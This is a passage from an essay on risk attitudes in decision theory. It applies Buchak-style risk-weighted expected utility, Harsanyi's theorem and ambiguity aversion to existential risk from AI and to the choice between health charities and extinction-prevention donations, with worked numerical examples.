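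### People who may never exist

The second method calculates how much each option is worth to each person, which requires her to have a welfare level in every possible outcome. Someone who is born only if humanity survives has no welfare level if it doesn't. Mogensen concludes that the gamble's value to her is undefined, and so is the sum over everyone who might exist. The first method still works because each outcome has a total, but it can override everyone's wishes.

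Mogensen considers several repairs. We could give non-existence a welfare of zero, but he finds this incredible, because he thinks people who never exist have no level of welfare, just as logic has no temperature. We could count only people who are certain to exist. That seems reasonable to him, but it makes attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to the distant future, since almost no one in it is certain to exist.

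A more elaborate repair calculates what the gamble is worth to each member of a possible population if that population exists. It adds up these values for each population, then applies R to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen rejects this repair using an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone uses R(p) = p². Gambles G and H differ only in the third state, where Csaba never exists under one gamble and has a life worth living under the other.

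| State | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba in G | Csaba in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | never exists | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | never exists | 1 |

Under G, each state has a different population, so the totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble is worth 4 + (⅔)² × 6, or 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the rule treats them as one event. Within that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or nothing, worth 2.5 each, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or nothing, worth 0.25. The event is therefore worth 5.25 instead of 10, and H is worth 4.56. The rule ranks H below G even though H only adds a good life. This happens because the rule applies R twice to some of the uncertainty, which REU doesn't allow.

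Mogensen claims only that he knows of no principle that avoids all these problems, so someone may still find one. His objection also doesn't affect the weaker version of Pettigrew's argument. A cautious donor can still apply her own risk function to total welfare, without claiming to do so out of respect for anyone else.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice may affect people's attitudes to risk as well as which people exist. In one of their examples, a woman can have a child in her twenties, who may be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up timid. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who is sure to be satisfied and will grow up bold. Suppose the very happy life is worth 10, the very unhappy life 0 and the satisfied life 5, and the first two are equally likely if she doesn't wait. If the timid child values an even chance of 10 or 0 at 2.5, his attitude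 favours waiting. If the bold child values it at 7.5, her attitude favours not waiting. Whichever child the woman has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice.

A natural solution is to judge each option by the attitudes to risk people would have under it. In a second example, a couple will have one child and can live in a quiet suburb, where the child would grow up timid, or a hectic city, where the child would grow up bold. Suppose that a happy life is worth 11 in the suburb and 10 in the city, that an unhappy life is worth 1 in the suburb and 0 in the city, and that the child is equally likely to be happy or unhappy in either place. The suburb is worth 3.5 by the timid child's attitude, and the city is worth 7.5 by the bold child's. On this approach, the couple should choose the city, even though the suburb offers the same chances of slightly better lives.

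A society choosing between a stable AI order and a more turbulent future could face the same difficulty if living under the order made people timid. The society could avoid this by fixing one attitude to risk in advance, as Buchak's default does, but it would then no longer be following the attitudes of the people its choice affects.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that these attitudes deserve much weight in any case. If an attitude to risk is just a personal policy for pursuing one's aims, it doesn't determine what is good for a person. They allow a possible exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. This exception matters for AI because elected governments may decide whether to allow dangerous systems, though future people and foreigners do not elect them.

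### A society more cautious than its members

A society might want to be careful even if its members are not. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that limits how far it can go. Suppose that each member ranks risky options by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Everyone uses the same probabilities and the population is fixed. Society's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

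W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The indifference condition means that society's value for an option can depend only on what the option is worth to each member. For each member, the value of a coin flip between two options is exactly halfway between the values of the two. The same is true for society, because it also maximizes expected utility. A curved function of the members' utilities would not always give the halfway value, so W has to be linear. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, it must give at least one member positive weight.

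The theorem allows ordinary caution about wealth but not extra caution about utility itself. If each member's utility is concave in consumption, W is too, as it is for Jones's planner. Suppose an AI has an equal chance of giving every citizen a utility of 10 or giving every citizen 0, while going without it gives everyone 4. Every citizen prefers the AI, because its expected utility is 5. A society that maximized the expected square root of average utility would overrule them, because it would value the AI at 1.58 and the alternative at 2. So would a society that applied the risk function R(p) = p² to gambles over average utility, because it would value the AI at 2.5 and the alternative at 4.

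Such a society must be prepared to defy a unanimous preference. Pettigrew accepts this, and he points out that expected utility theory can also require it when people disagree about probabilities. For example, suppose two countries are considering a joint AI project that will leave one of them better off by 10 and the other worse off by 12. Each is 80% sure it will be the winner, so each expects to gain 5.6. Together they are certain to lose 2, and a planner who cared about both would rightly stop them. But these countries agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. When citizens agree on the odds and on what is at stake, as in the theorem, overruling them all is much harder to defend.

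Harsanyi's theorem does not apply if the members of society follow REU. Society may then be as cautious as they are, but the example of Ann and Bob shows that it may still have to choose between respecting a preference that all its members share and being impartial about who gets what.

### Risks that everyone shares

Jones's planner is indifferent between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a tenth of the population. Any society that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions is also indifferent if its members care only about their own survival and the tenth is chosen at random, because each member then has a 10% chance of dying either way.

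People's caution about their own deaths doesn't by itself give a society grounds to be especially careful about extinction. If everyone uses R(p) = p², each person values a 90% chance of survival 81% as much as certain survival, whether or not the others would die with her. But to a planner who applies the same function to the total number of survivors, it matters whether people would die together. She considers a 10% chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 19% of people.

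Concern for later generations is a reason, unrelated to risk aversion, to think a shared 10% risk of extinction worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Pettigrew cites Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Pettigrew illustrates this with a population that recovers within a thousand years and could then last a billion. On similar assumptions, humanity would lose at most about 800 billion years of life if a tenth of its members died, while a 10% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of a billion billion. Anyone who values those later lives will think the shared risk far worse, provided they would be good lives on the whole.

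Natural selection may also have made people more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately, as Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argue in work that Growiec and Prettner cite. If every member of a lineage has a separate 10% chance of dying before having children, slightly larger families can make up the loss. If instead each generation has a 10% chance of all dying together before having children, the lineage's chance of lasting 50 generations is about 0.5%, however large its families are. This may explain why people dread extinction, but it doesn't show that they ought to, since selection favours whatever leaves descendants.

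*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses a similar contrast to study impatience. For people who care about their children, having children partly offsets the risk of their own death, but not the risk of extinction. The paper finds that extinction risk always increases impatience, whether the decision-maker is a selfish individual, a dynasty or a social planner. More impatient people discount the future more heavily, so they have less reason to pay to prevent extinction, which is the paradox of the title.

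Growiec and Prettner suggest that if society gives extinction more weight than its probability warrants, economists can add that extra weight to the discount rate. This seems to be the wrong adjustment, because at γ = 2 a higher discount rate makes their planner accept a larger risk of immediate extinction. Greater fear of extinction would therefore make her more willing to gamble on AI.

Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% risk that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. The forum reader who noted this objected that almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Anyone with even slight concern for future generations, the reader argued, should think the gamble is worse than that plan, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children and carry on much of what people value.

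Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are similar. He also noted that a survival lottery would give people equal chances but very unequal lives. A shared gamble leaves everyone alive or everyone dead, so a strong egalitarian might prefer it. Both points are reasonable and explain some of the horror at the plan. But neither makes the gamble acceptable, and the critic is right that the basic model cannot represent what is lost when nobody survives.

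### Who will actually decide

All of these principles assume that someone is choosing on society's behalf. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and they think these people's careers suggest unusually little aversion to existential risk. Humanity might then act as if it were much less risk-averse than the average person, or even risk-seeking. Growiec and Prettner therefore treat their results for γ at or below 1 partly as a description of what leaders might do, although they think a higher γ fits most individuals. In their model, a lower γ makes a far larger risk of extinction acceptable.

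As evidence, they mention that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 to 25% in interviews, while their companies were still pressing ahead when the paper appeared in April 2026. This is weaker evidence of boldness than it looks. A leader who thinks a rival will otherwise build an AI with a 20% risk may prefer to build one with a 15% risk. If the two AIs are otherwise alike, that is the better choice under any attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that competition and geopolitics may push leaders into the gamble, but under such pressure a cautious leader can act the same way as a reckless one.

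The number of people who can decide also matters. If five developers could each launch a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of being bold enough to do it, the chance that at least one launches is 41%. Unlike the hikers' leader, who could turn everyone back, a cautious developer cannot stop the others by declining to launch.

Direct evidence of how much risk the public would accept seems scarce. Pettigrew's claim that most people are risk-averse rests on studies of individual choices, and Haggstrom has no survey to support his guess about public opinion. Surveys about how likely a catastrophe is do not measure how much risk people would tolerate. A useful survey would need to specify what AI offers and what would happen without it, since Jones's planner would accept much more risk for longer lives and faster growth than for faster growth alone. It would also need separate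 questions about a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a tenth of humanity, because a planner cannot infer people's attitude to the first from how they treat risks to their own lives.

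## Small donations, repeated gambles and one gamble for everyone

Anyone who gives to charity chooses an attitude to risk on behalf of strangers. In the 2019 Parfit Memorial Lecture, published as a transcript by the Global Priorities Institute (2019), Buchak discussed a donor who can pay for either a health programme that is practically certain to do some good or work that slightly lowers the chance of nuclear annihilation. Her choice resembles a society's choice about AI on a tiny scale. But her gift is one among millions, and she may give again next year, so caution might matter less for her than for a society that gambles once.

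### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak calls work to prevent nuclear war "existential insurance" because it lowers the chance of something much worse than the present. An "existential lottery ticket" instead raises the chance of something much better, such as human immortality or the settlement of other galaxies.

In her example, the catastrophe is worth −200 and the health programme adds two units of utility whatever happens. Suppose also that the present state of the world is worth 0, a wonderful future is worth 200, and the catastrophe and the wonderful future each have a 5% chance. A gift to insurance cuts the chance of catastrophe to 4%, and a gift to the lottery ticket raises the chance of the wonderful future to 6%.

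| Gift | Added expected utility | Added REU with R(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 2 | 3.82 |
| Health programme | 2 | 2 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 2 | 0.22 |

An expected utility maximizer is indifferent between the three options. The cautious donor ranks insurance first and the lottery ticket last, while a risk-seeking donor, whose risk function is concave, reverses the order. Insurance raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.95 to 0.96, which raises R by 0.0191. The ticket also raises the chance of the wonderful future by 0.01, but this raises R by only 0.0011. This difference explains Buchak's ranking, which, unlike Pettigrew's argument, relies on the assumption that nothing is worse than extinction.

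The donor's attitude to risk therefore gives her little reason to put health first when the averages are equal. She would do so only if her exponent were above about 100. She would then care about almost nothing except the worst outcome, which the health programme slightly improves. Buchak also assumes that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. If extinction were infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability would beat any health programme.

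Whether preventing extinction counts as insurance depends on how likely extinction is. Suppose humanity either survives, which is worth 0, or dies out, which is worth −200. With R(p) = p², the donor prefers a one-point reduction in extinction risk to the health programme only if the chance of survival is above about one half. If she thinks extinction is 95% likely, the reduction adds only 0.22 to her REU, because this R gives little weight to a small chance of the better outcome. Among people who worry about AI, this kind of risk aversion therefore gives the most pessimistic the least reason to fund safety instead of health.

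Ambiguity aversion favours the health programme. Donors know roughly how much good malaria nets do, but nobody knows how much a gift reduces the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the reduction could be anything from zero to two percentage points, and the lottery ticket's effect is equally uncertain. Under α-maxmin with expected utility, insurance and the ticket are each worth 4(1 − α), so a donor with α above 0.5 prefers the health programme. She is indifferent between insurance and the ticket because this rule ignores whether the uncertain benefit comes in good worlds or bad ones. If she also uses R(p) = p², insurance is worth 7.68(1 − α), and she chooses it if α is below about 0.74. A donor who dislikes both risk and ambiguity could therefore prefer either insurance or the health programme.

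### Splitting the money

Many donors divide their money between charities. Expected utility theory gives them little reason to do so, at least when saving a second hundred lives matters as much as saving the first hundred. In Buchak's example, a donor has two dollars to give to charities A and B. Each dollar does three units of good if the charity's method works and one if it doesn't. If each method has an even chance of working, every division of the money does four units of good on average.

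With R(p) = p², giving both dollars to one charity is worth 3. Splitting them is worth 3.25 if the two methods succeed or fail independently. If one method succeeds exactly when the other fails, splitting guarantees four units and is worth 4. If they always succeed or fail together, splitting makes no difference. The donor will even accept a somewhat worse second charity to spread the risk. When the methods are independent, she splits as long as a dollar to B produces more than about 2.33 units when its method works.

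An ambiguity-averse donor's choice depends on whether the unknown probabilities offset each other. Suppose each method's chance of working lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If both chances could be at their lowest together, splitting has the same worst case as giving everything to A, so she gains nothing from it. If the two chances must add up to one, perhaps because the charities rely on rival scientific theories, splitting is worth exactly 4 whatever the chances are. Giving everything to A is worth 5 − 2α, so she splits when α is above 0.5.

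This advice depends on what other people give. If most donors already support A, a cautious donor who cares about the total result should give everything to B. Buchak therefore thinks it matters more that donors spread their money as a group than that each donor does so individually.

### Aversion to making no difference

People often prefer the health programme for a different reason: money spent on preventing extinction will almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a donor, Evie, whose $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of saving humanity, but will very probably help someone if she gives it to a health charity. Her reluctance to fund work on extinction reflects an aversion to risk in the difference she makes herself, which can conflict with wanting the world to go well. It may look like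 ordinary risk aversion, but supporting the health charity hardly makes the world safer.

Greaves and colleagues show the conflict with a coin flip. If the agent does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A makes it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while option B makes it worth 10 on heads and 20 + x on tails. For any positive x, B stochastically dominates A, because both give an even chance of 10 and B's other outcome is better. But A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds either nothing or 20 + x. An agent with square-root utility over the difference she makes chooses A for any x below 20. (The paper gives 2.5, but its own formula implies 20.)

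A government could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose that without AI, other dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity. AI would remove those dangers but has an independent 8% chance of killing everyone, and survival is equally good either way. AI raises the chance of survival from 90% to 92%, so anyone who cares only about survival should adopt it. But AI also has a 7.2% chance of killing people who would otherwise have lived, against a 9.2% chance of saving people who would otherwise have died. If the government counts these outcomes as −1 and +1 and applies R(p) = p² to the difference its choice makes, adopting AI scores −0.13 and doing nothing scores 0. The government would then reject AI to avoid causing a disaster, even though this leaves humanity with a 10% chance of extinction instead of 8%.

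Several people who each want to be sure of making a difference can also do worse as a group. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives without the harm. But with R(p) = p² applied to the lives each saves, the risky project is worth only as much to each of them as saving one life for certain. Both therefore choose the safe project unless its harm is at least as bad as losing one life.

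Ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes leads to similar losses, though it need not violate stochastic dominance. Rio and Renzo could avoid their losses by considering the difference they make together. But Greaves and colleagues point out that there is no obvious reason to stop at two people, and including everyone leads back towards simply caring about how the world goes. They accept that a person may want to make a difference so that her own life has more meaning, and they don't call this wrong. But it is a poor reason for a government to accept a higher risk of extinction.

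### The Rethink Priorities model

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how much these attitudes matter for actual donations. It compares existential-risk projects with malaria nets, campaigns to free hens from cages and better conditions for farmed shrimp. For REU over states of the world, its model uses eight states, one for each combination of three possibilities: that hens suffer immensely, that shrimp do, and that an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

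Other rules in the model apply to the difference a donation makes. One applies REU to that difference. Another, weighted linear utility, gives bad effects extra weight according to their size. A third, a form of ambiguity aversion, calculates the expected difference under many assumptions and gives extra weight to the worst results. The model also applies this ambiguity aversion to REU over states.

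The table gives some results for moderate risk aversion and, where it applies, the higher level of ambiguity aversion. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000 spent, and a negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Donation | Expected value | REU over states | REU over states, ambiguity-averse | REU over difference made | Expected difference, ambiguity-averse |
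|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project has a larger expected effect than the conservative one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to increase the danger. Both rows assume the effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. If they last only 100 to 1,000 years, the projects are roughly comparable to cage-free campaigns even when judged by expected value.

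REU over states, which is closest to Buchak's own rule, keeps the risky existential-risk project first. REU over the difference made ranks both existential-risk projects below doing nothing, even with little risk aversion. For example, someone might give up saving ten people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. Under this rule, she would support none of the existential-risk projects in the model. If her risk function is R(p) = pⁿ, her exponent is only about 1.3. Given the objections to difference-making risk aversion, this result is weak evidence against funding the projects.

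The risky project looks worse in the columns with ambiguity aversion. Its score there is strongly negative even for a donor who cares only about the state of the world, because she fears that it might backfire. The conservative project keeps a high score in both columns, so a cautious donor has good reason to ask how likely a project is to increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

Cage-free campaigns beat malaria nets under almost every rule and level of caution that Rethink Priorities tried. This result depends on its estimates that hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and can suffer a good deal compared with humans. With much lower estimates of how much hens can suffer, the campaigns come within a factor of ten of malaria nets. Many of the other inputs are guesses too, and the model leaves out the futures full of misery that drove Pettigrew's result. It also covers only small, single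 donations.

### Whether caution survives the long run

Most donors give many times, and Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most cautious people would prefer a lifelong policy of maximizing expected value, and that this preference should guide their individual choices. By the law of large numbers, if someone takes the same gamble many times and the results are independent, her average result will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected value. Because the average of a long enough series is nearly certain, even a cautious agent should prefer the series with the higher average. If she should also make each choice as part of the best overall series, a rule called resolute choice, she should maximize expected value every time.

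Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* illustrates this with two ways to spend $50. One pays for surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness. The other supports lobbying for better sanitation, which has a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases. An agent with square-root utility prefers surgery if she makes the choice once, but prefers to fund lobbying every time if she will make it more than 2,540 times. With the utility function ln(v + 1), the threshold is about 5,060.

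For REU with R(p) = p², Wilkinson puts the number of donations needed at 11, but the formula implies about 320,000. Under this risk function, a gamble is worth the average result of the worse of two independent plays. Over 10,000 donations, lobbying prevents 10,100 cases on average, but the worse of two such series averages only about 9,530, while surgery guarantees 10,000. So many donations are needed because lobbying is only 1% better on average. If each success prevented 200 cases, about 110 donations would be enough. Risk aversion can therefore favor the safe option for far longer than a human lifetime when the gamble is only slightly better on average, but it stops doing so quickly when the gamble is much better.

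Wilkinson proves that, for most utility functions and all continuous risk functions, a long enough series leads the cautious agent to agree with expected value. He then argues that the exceptions are important enough that risk aversion still matters. If two options have the same expected value, a cautious agent may prefer the safer one however often she faces the choice. With an exponential utility function, her willingness to gamble doesn't depend on earlier wins or losses, so repetition never changes her mind. And however many decisions come later, caution can change the present one if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons against Japan, which no series of ordinary choices could balance out. He is right that two theories can agree about thousands of everyday choices and still differ in an important way if they disagree about choices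 like Truman's.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues for following expected value without relying on repeated gambles. A donor who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there is apart from her gift. Her gift determines whether the total reaches a particular level only if the rest of the world falls just short of that level. If the value of the rest of the world could lie anywhere in a very wide range, each unit she adds raises the chance of reaching the level by about the same amount, so her chance of reaching any level depends on how much she adds on average. The option with the higher average then stochastically dominates, and both REU and concave utility must favour it.

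For example, compare one sure unit of value with a coin flip between 2.2 units and nothing. With R(p) = p², the coin flip on its own is worth only 0.55 units. But suppose the value of the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution, in which probability falls off exponentially on either side of the centre. The coin flip then stochastically dominates the sure unit once the standard deviation is above about 8.5. A normal distribution would not be enough, however wide, because its tails are too thin.

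Long shots need much more background uncertainty to dominate a sure gain. A 1% chance of 110 units has the same average as the coin flip, but it dominates the sure unit only when the background's standard deviation is above about 800. Tarsney sees this as an advantage of judging options by stochastic dominance alone. People would usually have to follow expected value, but they could decline tiny chances of astronomical benefits, such as Evie's.

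The argument also requires that the gift's result be independent of how the rest of the world turns out. That is plausible for malaria nets but not for existential insurance, which helps only in worlds that would otherwise suffer a catastrophe. Background uncertainty can therefore remove a small donor's reason to split her money between health charities, as Buchak accepts, without removing her reason to prefer insurance to a lottery ticket.

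### A gamble that nobody can repeat

The long-run argument assumes that later gambles can make up for earlier losses, which is false if losing means extinction. Suppose that each of a series of new technologies multiplies the value of the future by 1.2 with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends humanity. Refusing all of them leaves the future worth 1. Accepting k of them is worth

(1.2 × 0.9)ᵏ = 1.08ᵏ by expected value

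(1.2 × 0.9²)ᵏ = 0.972ᵏ by REU with R(p) = p².

After ten technologies, the first figure is 2.16, the second is 0.75, and humanity has a 35% chance of having survived. The two rules disagree more with every repetition. An agent with square-root utility would also refuse any number of these gambles. The law of large numbers makes a long series of donations safer, but it also makes extinction almost certain over a long series of extinction risks.

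Tarsney's argument could still apply to a single choice, but only with an enormous amount of background uncertainty. In the earlier base case, a stable AI order was worth 10 and a war had a 0.15 chance of leading to a future worth 100. If the value of everything else follows a Laplace distribution, the war dominates only when the standard deviation is above about 143, which is more than the whole value of a flourishing human future. Someone who thinks the universe may contain many other civilizations could be that uncertain. But she would also have to think that their fate is independent of humanity's, and if AI is hard to control on Earth, it is probably hard to control elsewhere too. Someone who cares only about humanity's future has no such background uncertainty, so the argument does not affect her caution about the war.

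Risk aversion still calls for caution when many people each contribute a small part of the danger. Suppose that humanity has a 5% chance of extinction, and that a developer's product would add one hundredth of a percentage point to it while benefiting everyone if humanity survives. With R(p) = p², the benefit has to be about twice as large as expected value would require, and shrinking the added risk doesn't change that ratio. The developer's product adds to a single risk that everyone shares, whereas a donor can treat her gift to a health charity as one small, independent gamble among millions.
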